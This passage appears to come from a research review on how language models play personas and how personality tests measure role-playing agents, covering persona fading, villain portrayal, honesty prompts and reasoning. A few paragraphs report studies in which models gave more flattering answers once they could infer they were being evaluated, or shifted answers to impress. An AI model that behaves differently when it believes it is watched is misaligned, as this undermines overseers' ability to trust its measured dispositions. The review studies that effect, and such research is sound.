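Good interview answers did not show that the persona governs behaviour. Characters' trait scores had almost no relation to their efficacy, with rank correlations between −0.22 and +0.09 for the six models. Under all six models, characters who failed the interview check had slightly higher efficacy than those who passed.

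These correlations would be weak even if interviews were fairly informative. Most trait scores were close to the maximum, and each character's efficacy was a rough estimate because it was based on fewer than six decisions on average. Efficacy also depends on how unusual the character is. If the model's default actions already fit a kind character, her efficacy will be near zero however well the model portrays her. A better check would relate the interview scores to how often the model acted in character when its default action did not fit.

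Isolde Varne, the owner of the manor, is the clearest case of a character who answers one way and acts another. Her persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. In the replay with Claude Sonnet 5, she affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits each time. Yet when a decision called for force under the persona, she chose a more cautious option, and the model made the same choice without the persona. A tester who had only the interviews would have called the portrayal perfect. In GPT-5.5's replay, Isolde did act in line with the persona, keeping her guests locked in and unpaid until they obeyed.

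### Where the default persona lies inside the model

Removing the persona shows what a model does by default, but not why that default suits some characters better than others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in three open models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get one vector, or list of numbers, per role, then calculated the directions along which these vectors differed most.

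The main direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The vector for the default assistant was only 3 per cent of the range from the consultants' end. It was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. The largest difference between roles therefore seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

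This helps explain why an assistant's default answers so often fit a diligent character. A parallel analysis with traits instead of roles put "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at the assistant's end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. This pattern also fits the trouble models had in HEART-Bench with the character low in conscientiousness. However, a role's position along this direction is not a personality score and does not show how the role would answer a particular questionnaire item.

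Lu and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by changing activations while the models played 50 roles close to the assistant. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. When they pushed further, it began to talk about praying to the god of the code. How fully a model adopts a persona can therefore vary greatly even when the prompt stays the same.

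*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares playing a character with writing about one. The researchers broke the activations of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, into separate features and found some that made it behave more like an assistant. These features were partly active when the model played a janitor or a dog, but were absent in the later layers when it wrote a story with characters in it. Only a handful of features passed the researchers' filters, so the finding is tentative. A follow-up experiment would be to ask a model to write what Isolde does next, instead of asking it to be Isolde, and see whether she becomes less cautious.

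The default can also shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant persona when discussing coding, but moved away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's self-awareness. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions and found drift there too, substantial in some models and almost absent in others. A tester who measures the default in a fresh conversation may therefore compare the character with the wrong baseline. ANIMASK avoids this by removing the persona at the same point in the same conversation history.

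### Personas that fade

A persona can also lose its influence during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and gave the model test questions after each cut. One of the tests was InCharacter's Big Five interview.

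As the conversations grew longer, the characters' trait scores moved away from the correct values and towards the scores of the same model without a persona. The effect was stronger when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked the character about itself. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. The conversations fitted within the models' context limits, so the models still had access to the persona.

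The models' scores drifted towards the default, whereas confusion alone should have scattered them in all directions. In the earlier formula, the weight w on the character fell while the default m continued to influence the scores. The models' wording also drifted towards the default. By the end of the conversations, 41 per cent fewer word patterns distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one.

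ANIMASK found no such fading, since the typical character's interview scores did not change over a replay. Its models are newer and its replays much shorter, with a median of 18 rounds. Its prompt also places the persona after the story's history, close to where the model starts writing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put the persona at the beginning, where tens of thousands of words could eventually separate it from the question. Developers could test whether moving or repeating the persona stops the fading.

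A personality test given at the start of a conversation may therefore measure the character only when the model is playing it most closely. After a long series of requests for recipes, a model playing Lestat could answer much more like the default assistant.

### Why villains are harder to play

Removing the persona should matter most for characters who are unlike an assistant, and several studies have found that models play immoral characters less well. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. The average score for staying in character was 3.21 for moral heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models had trouble with selfishness as well as cruelty.

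The models did not always make villains nicer. In one scene, two ancient rulers are supposed to manipulate each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout, trade insults and shove each other, whereas GLM-4.6 kept them calculating and controlled. On ANIMASK's scale, replacing deceit with an open insult is a step down from "cross" to "oppose", even though the scene gets louder.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, made models choose between a role's values and an ethical principle in nearly 24,000 dilemmas. The share of choices in favour of the role ranged from 13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59 per cent for GPT-4.1. The researchers attribute the choices against the role to the models' ethical training, but the roles themselves may be partly responsible. They started as one-sentence descriptions, such as a trade compliance officer who provides information on export rules, and GPT-4o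 then wrote values for them that opposed the ethical option. A compliance officer who reports a violation is still acting in character. The researchers also reported no test without the role, which would show how many of the ethical choices the models would have made anyway.

Villains could also be harder to play because scheming takes more skill to write than kindness. Jun and colleagues provide the best evidence that training plays a part. All five models they tested scored between 5.9 and 9.2 points lower out of 100 when acting scenes with mostly immoral characters than scenes with mostly moral ones. They then compared OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people prefer. The gap grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The score for staying in character rose slightly in the moral scenes, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell by almost half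 in the immoral ones, from 13.4 to 7.0. Preference training can't be the only cause, since there was already a gap before it.

Their remedy applies a partial form of persona removal to every word. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is with the full persona, and again with a version that leaves out the immoral parts. If z₁ and z₂ are the logarithms of these two probabilities, the adjusted score of a word is

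z = z₁ + (z₁ − z₂)

Suppose a polite word scores −1 with either version of the persona, while a threatening word scores −2 with the full version and −4 with the cleaned one. Normally the polite word is more likely. After the adjustment, the polite word stays at −1, but the threatening word rises to −2 + 2 = 0 and becomes the more likely of the two. The method strengthens the effect of the persona's immoral parts.

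In the immoral scenes, it raised the score for staying in character from 6.4 to 14.4 with Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 with Mistral Small. The immoral parts of the persona evidently influenced the models' choice of words, but too weakly to determine it. The scores were still low, so weak influence was only part of the problem.

As the researchers added more immoral characters to a scene, performance declined most for the parts of the persona that described morality and goals, while personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness held up fairly well. A Big Five test measures those traits, so it would mainly check the part of a villain that models already play best.

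## Asking for honest answers, and other changes of wording

When an agent playing a villain gives an assistant's polite answers, a tester may want to add "please answer honestly" to the questionnaire. A person knows whose honesty the tester means, but for a role-playing agent the request could mean at least three things: that the character should describe itself truthfully, that the actor model should drop the character and answer as itself, or that the respondent, whether character or model, should avoid flattering answers. Psychologists usually mean the third, because people tend to give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias.

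Which meaning the agent uses makes little difference for Hermione, because she and the assistant that plays her are both truthful and diligent. It matters much more for characters who lie, misjudge themselves or don't want to take the test.

### Three awkward respondents

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes a persona for a compulsive liar, who lies "even when the truth would be easier". Suppose he is also a careless worker, and the tester asks him to rate the item "Does a thorough job". In character, he will probably claim to be very thorough. His answer is valid as a prediction of how he would fill in the form, but not as a measure of how thorough he is, which is what InCharacter's human raters judged.

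Asking the compulsive liar to be honest does not help, because he would lie after that request too. If the agent does admit to careless work, its score will agree better with the raters, but only because it has stopped playing the character's most obvious trait. A perfectly consistent liar would be easier to test. For example, another persona in the same study has to "state the opposite" of every factual claim, so a tester could reverse its answers as with a reversed item. This would not work for the compulsive liar, who may make up anything.

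Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the comedy series *The Big Bang Theory*, often offends his friends without noticing. If a tester asks whether he is considerate and kind to almost everyone, he may sincerely say yes. That answer accurately describes how he sees himself, but it is a poor measure of his agreeableness. Asking him not to flatter himself won't change his answer, because he already believes it. The tester needs an outside view, either from the actor model speaking about Sheldon or from an interviewer who notices the insults in his replies.

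An agent playing Draco Malfoy might refuse to take the test, and a request for honesty would give it no reason to cooperate, because refusing is not dishonest. When Wang and colleagues interviewed such an agent about the laws of the universe, it replied that it had "better things to do than waste my time on trivial matters". In self-report tests, the researchers recorded refusals as "Neutral", but these should be recorded as refusals. For option conversion, they told the interviewer model to mark refusals with an "x", which at least keeps them separate from moderate answers. A rude refusal is also some evidence of low agreeableness, though it reveals little about the character's openness.

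### The wording in two published studies

In InCharacter's self-report test, Wang and colleagues asked agents whether they thought a statement "applies to you" and told them to reply with a number from 1 to 5. The prompt contains no request for honesty, and the six test methods listed in the instructions for their code do not include an honesty variant. Their results therefore cannot show how asking for honesty would affect the answers.

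Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, included an instruction to answer honestly in one of their prompts. They gave five models the answers from 826 completed personality questionnaires and had them write a persona to fit each set. The models then answered two questionnaires as those personas. For the Eysenck questionnaire, which has 24 yes-or-no questions, the prompt told them to answer "based on your honest assessment". For the Big Five Inventory, they had to rate how well each statement "describes you", with no mention of honesty.

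The two questionnaires differ in their items and answer options, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the word "honest". The results do suggest that the models stayed in character. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, and the two sets of extraversion scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 for every model. If "honest" had made the models speak for themselves, their Eysenck answers would have been much the same for every persona and could not have correlated so strongly with the Big Five scores.

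The personas could also admit to unattractive traits. When the researchers changed the source answers to give the highest possible neuroticism, GPT-4o's personas averaged 5.96 out of 6 on that trait, up from 3.06. But these personas were easy for the model to follow because their descriptions often repeated the questionnaire items almost word for word. A character from a novel would give the model more room to interpret the request differently.

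The Eysenck questionnaire also has a lie scale, intended to detect flattering answers. Its questions include whether respondents have ever cheated at a game and whether they always practise what they preach. Few people can truthfully give the virtuous answer to every question, so a high score suggests that the respondent is trying to look good. Four of the five models averaged at least 5.90 out of 6, despite the request for an honest assessment.

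These scores may still be faithful to the personas. One of them, a freelance writer called Alex, has "never cheated, stolen, or taken advantage of others" according to his description, so 6 is the correct score for him. GPT-4o had filled in the source questionnaires while simulating students, and these already averaged 5.89 on this scale, so any flattery probably entered before the models wrote the personas. A lie scale cannot distinguish a very virtuous respondent from one who pretends to be, and the only evidence about an invented person is the description.

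Human raters find the scale confusing too. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed poorly on the longer version of the Eysenck questionnaire, with a kappa of 43.8 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to its "Lying" dimension, on which they take a high score to mean honesty.

### Flattering answers in newer models

Social desirability bias is harder to detect than a habit of agreeing, because reversed items do not expose it. An agent that answers to look good agrees with favourable items and disagrees with unfavourable ones. On the Big Five Inventory, it could score 5 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and 1 for neuroticism, with perfect internal consistency.

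According to Amidei and colleagues, a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues found that models from several families gave more socially desirable Big Five answers once they could infer that they were being evaluated. An agent that sees one question in a fresh conversation has fewer clues that it is taking a personality test than one that sees all 44 items at once, which may be another advantage of InCharacter's interviews.

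*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with newer models. The study tested seven models without personas, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and measured Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with questions about everyday situations. The baseline prompt included the promise "Your answers are private and will not be judged, scored, or shared." In other conditions, the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre or undergoing an evaluation for a court.

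Most models scored lower on the three traits when the situation rewarded a good impression, and higher when it rewarded a bad one. The changes were clearest for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and generally larger in the job setting than in the legal one. Openly telling the models to make a bad impression had a much stronger effect than hinting at it. Every condition included either a promise of privacy or a reason to impress, so the experiment does not show how much the promise itself reduced flattery.

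The same shift could be good acting when a model plays a character. Malfoy would probably exaggerate his virtues if he wanted a job, so an agent that does the same while playing him is not showing a fault in the actor model.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, did use personas. They wrote 50 descriptions from known Big Five profiles, using adjectives with modifiers such as "extremely" and "a bit". Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 60 statements as each persona, rating them from 1 to 7. The researchers told each persona to answer as honestly as possible in one condition, and to give a really good impression in the other. For each model and trait, the effect size is

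d = (average change in score) / (standard deviation of the changes)

A positive d means a change in the favourable direction, which for neuroticism is a lower score. All 45 combinations of nine models and five traits showed a statistically significant change in that direction. Okada and colleagues describe the effects as similar in size to those in people given the same instructions.

That comparison needs care, because d depends on how uniform the changes are as well as how large they are. If 50 personas change by half a point on average with a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 2. If the standard deviation is 1, the same average change gives a d of 0.5. So a model that raises every persona's score by nearly the same amount will have a large d even if that amount is small.

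The experiment also lacked a condition with no instruction about honesty, so all of the difference could have come from the request to make a good impression, with the request for honesty having no effect. The researchers checked the honest answers against the intended profiles, but they used a correlation, which would not change if a model made all 50 personas too agreeable by the same amount.

### Taking the reward out of flattery

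As a remedy, Okada and colleagues make the respondent choose between two almost equally desirable statements. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, then formed 30 pairs of statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. The statements in each pair measure different traits. An invented example is "I have a vivid imagination" against "I pay attention to details". The respondent answers on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

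The scoring model shows why this should help. Each statement has an appeal u that depends on the respondent's trait, and the answer depends on the difference

(u_right − u_left) / √2

If a wish to impress adds the same amount b to both statements, the difference becomes (u_right + b − u_left − b)/√2, and b cancels out. But b remains in the rating when the respondent rates one statement at a time.

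With the pairs, only 4 of the 45 effects remained statistically significant. The scores matched the intended profiles somewhat less well, although most correlations were still at least 0.5. Part of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The method suits role-play because it works whether the character or the actor model is doing the flattering. But if a tester wants to know how Malfoy would present himself, the pairs would remove some of his characteristic boasting.

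The closest test of asking models for sincerity used political survey questions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) simulated 5,441 American survey respondents, each with a profile of eight attributes such as age, religion and party. Three models answered ten questions on subjects such as refugees and health insurance, and the researchers compared the answers with those of real respondents. Adding a preamble that encouraged sincerity did not systematically improve the match.

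Changing the questions to the third person worked better. The researchers asked how "this respondent" would assess the issue instead of asking for the respondent's opinion, and they made some questions more neutral. This brought the answers closer to the human ones for two of the three models. When they changed only the grammatical person, Llama 3.1 8B improved reliably on both measures, and GPT-4.1-mini showed less bias towards desirable answers.

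These results concern political opinions, and the real respondents may also have flattered themselves. Even so, a third-person question makes clear whose view the tester wants. "Is Sheldon kind?" doesn't rely on Sheldon's poor self-knowledge, and it avoids the ambiguity about honesty. It also changes the test, because the model can answer from information about Sheldon without playing him.

### The missing comparison

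None of these experiments isolates the effect of asking a role-played character to be honest. Popa and colleagues used no personas, Okada and colleagues compared honesty with deliberate flattery, and Chapala and colleagues studied the opinions of demographic groups. A suitable experiment would test a model with and without a persona, each with and without the request for honesty.

The earlier formula, y = w·c + (1 − w)·m, shows why all four are necessary. If a model with a default agreeableness m of 4 plays a rude character with a true score c of 1.5, and the character's weight w is 0.6, the agent scores 2.5. The table gives invented results for three possible effects of the request.

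| Effect of asking for honesty | Persona: before → after | No persona: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays the character more exactly (w rises to 0.8) | 2.5 → 2.0 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| The model partly drops the character (w falls to 0.3) | 2.5 → 3.25 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| The model's default becomes less flattering (m falls to 3.5) | 2.5 → 2.3 | 4.0 → 3.5 |

A tester who used only the conditions with a persona could not tell whether a score fell because the model played the character more accurately or because its default answers became less flattering. The conditions without a persona show whether the default changed. A kind character with a true score of 4 would be of little use here because its score matches the default.

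The experiment should also include a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "Please answer every question", because any addition to the prompt might change the answers. The tester could also spell out each possible meaning of "answer honestly": "answer as the character would, even if the character would lie", "describe the character accurately", or "answer as yourself, not as the character". If "answer honestly" alone gave the same scores as one of these, that would be good evidence that the model understands it that way.

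### Adapted questions and added examples

Wang and colleagues found that 7 of the 60 questions on the 16Personalities test mention things, such as films, phones or deadlines, that some characters would not know. They had GPT-4 adapt these questions to each character where necessary, and it changed the wording in 136 of 224 cases. For characters from Harry Potter, for example, "books and movies" became "tales and legends".

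The interview's accuracy rose from 80.7 to 81.8 per cent. With about 120 labels, the gain is roughly one label, too small to show that the adaptation helped. Agents often answered the original questions in character anyway. Adapting a question can also change what it measures, because somebody who loves legends may not care for films. Hermione hardly needed the adapted question, since her parents have no magic and she would know what a film is.

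Adding examples to the self-report test had a larger effect, and it lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues showed the agents three answers by other imaginary people before asking for their own. Accuracy fell from 63.3 to 56.1 per cent on the Big Five, or by about 11 of 157 labels, and from 65.6 to 59.5 per cent on 16Personalities. It also fell on both tests when the agents had to reason first.

The researchers suggest that answers from other personas interfered with the character. The choice of personas may have made this worse. One enjoys sport, one is "extremely honest" and one is empathetic, so all three are rather likeable. An agent playing a selfish character may have taken them as a model for how to answer. Replacing them with a cheat, a bully and a recluse would show whether the interference comes from any example answers or only from those of likeable personas.

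### Measuring a trait without relying on answers

Small changes of wording can alter a score even when the meaning stays the same. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) give an example in which equivalent questionnaire items produce different neuroticism ratings, and open questions produce yet another rating. They propose measuring the trait partly from the model's internal activations.

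For extraversion, they would prompt the model to behave in an extraverted way, in an introverted way and neutrally, and average the activations in each condition. Let v_p be the vector from the introverted average to the extraverted one, and v_n the vector from the introverted average to the neutral one. The neutral model's position along the line between the extremes is

k = (v_n · v_p) / (v_p · v_p)

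A second model scores the introverted and extraverted replies from 0 to 100, which gives s₋ and s₊. The trait score is then

s = s₋ + k·(s₊ − s₋)

If the two kinds of reply score 10 and 90, and the neutral activations lie 40 per cent of the way along the line, the result is 10 + 0.4 × 80, or 42. Ma and colleagues report that these scores vary much less than those from existing methods when the questionnaire or the role-play set-up changes.

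A stable score is not necessarily valid, and this one still depends on the prompts that define the two extremes. The method is also designed to measure the model's own dispositions rather than a persona it performs, whereas someone testing a role-playing agent wants to measure the performance. A tester could replace the neutral prompt with the character's persona and see where it falls on the line. But the method limits k to values between 0 and 1, so it could not score a character as more extraverted than the extraverted prompt.

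*Beyond Persona Prompting* replaces the written persona with five trait values, which are fed into the model as numbers through small added components trained on questionnaire answers from 15,775 people. On items left out of the training, the pattern of answers resembled the human one about twice as closely as with written personas. This removes variation from the persona's wording, but the questionnaire still has to be in words. The method is also harder to apply to fictional characters, because raters would first have to supply their trait values.

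### What truth probes show

Researchers might distinguish the character's honesty from the model's if they could see whether the model treats its own statements as true. *When role playing do models believe what they say* comes closest to testing this. The researchers used 800 true and 800 false statements to train a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They then applied it to models playing 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin.

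The most useful statements are now known to be false, but the persona would have believed them. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. The researchers compared these with false statements that the persona would have rejected, on the same topics. They set the scale so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

Personas given in a prompt changed what Llama 3.3 70B said but had little effect on the probe's readings of how it represented the facts internally. The model identified itself as the assigned persona every time. Training it on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the readings for the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest rise, 0.28, was for statements that denied or excused historical atrocities, in a model trained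 on bad advice rather than historical role-play.

The researchers also had the models assert a false belief and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model trained on in-character answers defended the persona's false beliefs 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for beliefs that were true and part of the persona's world. It often abandoned the false belief while still speaking as the persona. An agent playing Darwin can therefore keep his name and manner while answering from modern knowledge, and asking for honesty might have the same effect as the challenge.

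The probes do not show whose honesty a personality test measures. They were trained on facts about the world, and "I am talkative", said by an agent playing Hermione, is not that kind of fact. The statement may be true of Hermione in the novels and have no clear truth value for the model. A reading of "false" also does not show that anyone is being dishonest. A novelist who writes Malfoy's lies, for example, knows that they are false but is not lying to the reader.

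The probe's readings are also uncertain, because it may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. The personas' false beliefs already scored about 0.38 before the training on in-character answers, well above the average for ordinary false statements.

But a tester could run a simple check, based on the statements used in the study, without access to activations. They could ask the agent playing Darwin to answer honestly and then ask whether light travels through the aether. Darwin would honestly say yes, while the model answering as itself would say no. Including a few such questions throughout a personality questionnaire, with and without the request for honesty, would show whether the request makes the model give its own views instead of the character's. The questions would have to cover more than the character's name and biography, because an agent can get those right and still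 answer everything else as itself.

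## Reasoning before choosing an answer

The instruction "think before you answer" is as ambiguous as "answer honestly" because it doesn't specify whose thinking the tester wants. The actor model can reason about the character from outside, as a critic would, or write the character's thoughts in the character's own voice. It can also choose an answer first and then write an explanation that fits. The table gives invented responses of each kind from an agent playing Sheldon Cooper and rating the Big Five item "Tends to find fault with others" from 1 to 5.

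| Form of reasoning | Invented response |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about Sheldon from outside | Sheldon constantly corrects his friends and tells them why they are wrong, so this item describes him well. Answer: 5 |
| Sheldon's own thoughts | I do not look for faults. They are simply there, and it would be unkind not to mention them. Answer: 2 |
| Explanation written to fit an answer | Answer: 4. Sheldon often criticises people but respects some of them, so moderate agreement fits best. |

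Reasoning about Sheldon from the outside leads to the answer human raters would probably give, while reasoning through his own thoughts leads to the one Sheldon himself would give. The explanation fitted to the answer adds no information, because the same two facts could have supported a 3 or a 5.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may only justify an answer it would have given anyway, such as a 4. To check, a tester can replace the reasoning with different reasoning and ask for the number again. If the answer is still 4, the reasoning had little effect on it.

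### Slightly more accurate, much less repeatable

Wang and colleagues tried a version of InCharacter's self-report test in which they told the agents to put their thoughts into words before choosing a number. GPT-4 then picked out the number from the reply. Their sample answers for a related version include "I quite enjoy engaging in sports activities", so they probably expected thoughts in the character's voice. The last three rows of the table give standard deviations as percentages of the scale's length.

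| | Big Five, direct | Big Five, reasoned | 16Personalities, direct | 16Personalities, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits right | 63.3% | 67.1% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| All traits right | 7.3% | 9.4% | 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Same item, different runs | 2.2% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Same trait score, different runs | 1.5% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Different items for one trait | 28.3% | 25.0% | 37.7% | 30.3% |

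The gain in accuracy is about six of 157 labels on the Big Five and one or two of about 120 on 16Personalities. Both gains are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy with reasoning is 65.0 per cent on the Big Five and 69.7 per cent on 16Personalities, which would halve the first gain and triple the second. When Qwen-110B rather than GPT-4 picked out the numbers, reasoning lowered accuracy on 16Personalities from 62.3 to 60.3 per cent.

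The loss of repeatability is much larger. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation was about 0.09 points (2.2 per cent of the range) for direct answers and half a point (12.5 per cent) for reasoned answers. An agent that answers 4, 4 and 5 in three runs has a standard deviation of 0.47. The direct answers therefore varied about as much as if one item in five had moved by a point in one of the three runs, and the reasoned answers about as much as if every item had.

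This is not surprising, because chance can affect every word of the reasoning, not only the final number, and a different opening thought can lead to a different answer. Sheldon might start from a friend's latest mistake in one run and from his own generosity in the next.

Accuracy can still rise, because the test counts only which side of the midpoint a score falls on. Suppose a character should score low on a trait. If the agent's score has an average of μ over many runs and a standard deviation of s, and follows a normal distribution, then

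P(right) = Φ((3 − μ)/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The run-to-run variation in the table is about 0.06 points for direct Big Five scores and 0.2 for reasoned ones. An agent with an average of 3.1 is on the wrong side, and with direct answers it is right in only 5 per cent of runs. If reasoning adds variation but leaves the average at 3.1, the agent is right in 31 per cent of runs without portraying the character any better. If reasoning also lowers the average to 2.95, the figure is 60 per cent.

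Variation has the opposite effect on an agent whose average was just on the right side of the midpoint. With an average of 2.9, it would be right in 95 per cent of runs with direct answers and 69 per cent with reasoned ones. So the overall change in accuracy depends partly on how many characters start on each side. A tester would need to average about twelve reasoned runs to get a score as stable as that of one direct run, since (5.1/1.5)² is 11.6.

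Reasoning made an agent's scores on different items about the same trait slightly more consistent within a single run. This may be because an agent that has just written about its love of painting is less likely to agree that it has few artistic interests.

But reasoning did not make the characters more distinct. The standard deviation of Big Five scores across the 32 agents fell from 0.71 to 0.68, although random variation should have raised it. If reasoning first had strengthened the character's influence on the answers, the agents' scores would have moved further apart. The average distance from the human ratings also barely changed, from 23.2 to 22.3 per cent of the scale.

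Wang and colleagues point out that a reasoning agent still has to turn its thoughts into a number, a step at which GPT-4 often erred when converting single interview answers. Sample answers from other imaginary people had lowered accuracy, and reasoning helped a little more when the prompt included them. Reasoned answers were then more accurate than direct ones by 4.4 points on the Big Five and 5.4 on 16Personalities. Writing out their thoughts may have helped the agents return to their own character.

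### Seventeen models with and without reasoning

*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* compares how 17 models score on six benchmarks when they answer directly and when they reason first. Reasoning tended to raise scores on InCharacter and RoleBench, and to lower them on CroSS-MR, SocialBench, CharacterEval and HPD, a set of Harry Potter dialogues. The drop was clearest on CroSS-MR.

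| Model | Direct | Reasoned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.93% | 46.74% | −7.19 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.29% | 26.97% | +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.39% | 32.13% | −13.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.96% | 39.78% | −16.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.40% | 41.80% | −14.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.10% | 58.20% | −0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61.80% | 48.54% | −13.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.92% | 48.76% | −14.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36.40% | 33.48% | −2.92 |
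| Gemma 2 9B | 62.92% | 50.11% | −12.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65.62% | 42.25% | −23.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.79% | 27.87% | −2.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.91% | 40.45% | −11.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.63% | 46.97% | −9.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.17% | 62.70% | −2.47 |
| Ministral 8B | 47.64% | 39.10% | −8.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.81% | 41.12% | −11.69 |

The average fell from 52.5 to 42.8 per cent. Only the smallest Qwen model gained, and it was close to guessing either way.

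To find out why, the researchers examined 50 cases per benchmark in which Qwen2.5 7B did worse with reasoning. They attribute the losses to "attention diversion" (the model has to reason and play a part at the same time) and "linguistic style drift" (its language becomes formal and orderly). Style drift cannot explain the losses on CroSS-MR, where only the chosen option counts. Attention diversion might, but the researchers examined only failures, so they could not tell whether the model was just as distracted when it succeeded.

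The researchers' example of a worse reply is also debatable. When somebody tells the pirate Jack Sparrow that his ship is gone, GPT-4 Turbo's direct reply is that it is "temporarily misplaced". In the reply from the reasoning model o1-mini, he pities whoever was foolish enough to take it. The researchers prefer the direct reply, but both sound like Sparrow.

On SocialBench's English questions about a character's style of behaviour, reasoning lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 81.6 to 50.4 per cent but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 63.7 to 89.2. Gemma 2 27B, which lost the most on CroSS-MR, gained almost 25 points. Distraction by reasoning does not easily explain such large changes in both directions. The scoring software may instead have sometimes failed to find the chosen letter in a long reply or a direct one. Counting the replies without a readable letter would show whether this is the cause.

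The other benchmarks provide little evidence that reasoning seriously harms role-play. With reasoning, the average score for the 17 models went from 2.53 to 2.52 on CharacterEval and from 0.50 to 0.48 on the English Big Five part of InCharacter. The InCharacter scores are at chance level, so they could hardly have shown a loss. The gains on RoleBench are also weak evidence of fidelity, because its score measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer.

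The study also tested models trained to reason. Four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 11 to 13 points lower on CroSS-MR than ordinary models of the same family and size. But QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 62.0 per cent, about the same as Qwen2.5 32B. Evidently, training a model to reason doesn't always make it worse at recognising motives.

### Writing the character's thoughts first

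*Guess What I am Thinking* reports gains on the same CroSS-MR questions, and on LifeChoice, from having five models write a character's inner thoughts before choosing an answer. The researchers' own method, MIRROR, has three steps. First, the model lists past events that the situation might bring to the character's mind and retrieves passages about them. Next, it predicts how other people would react. Finally, it discards irrelevant material and turns the rest into the character's thoughts.

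In the paper's example, Jon Snow, who has sworn to serve in the Night's Watch, considers deserting to join his brother Robb's rebellion. The model predicts that this would encourage Robb and disappoint Jon's commander, and that the Watch would hunt Jon down. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5.

| What Claude 3.5 wrote before answering | LifeChoice | CroSS-MR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.09% | 65.88% |
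| Thoughts based on a short introduction to the character | 61.19% | 68.98% |
| Thoughts based on retrieved passages as well | 62.76% | 70.58% |
| Thoughts written with MIRROR | 64.39% | 72.18% |
| MIRROR without the predicted reactions | 60.59% | 68.28% |
| MIRROR without the retrieved passages | 55.29% | 64.88% |

MIRROR without the passages did worse than answering without writing anything first. Guesses about other people's reactions may mislead a model that knows too little about the character's past. But writing thoughts based only on a short introduction helped, so reasoning without the passages is not always harmful.

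The gains are also suspiciously uniform. Adding retrieved passages to the simple thoughts raised accuracy for all five models by 1.57 points on LifeChoice and 1.60 points on CroSS-MR. Tests of five different models would almost never agree to two decimal places, and a 1.60-point gain on CroSS-MR's 445 questions would mean 7.12 more correct answers, which is not a whole number. Until somebody checks the raw results, the gains are weak evidence that thoughts help and even weaker evidence of how much they help.

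The test set-up may affect scores more than the added thoughts do. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.1 per cent on CroSS-MR in this study without added thoughts, but 44.2 per cent in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*. That gap is larger than any gain from MIRROR.

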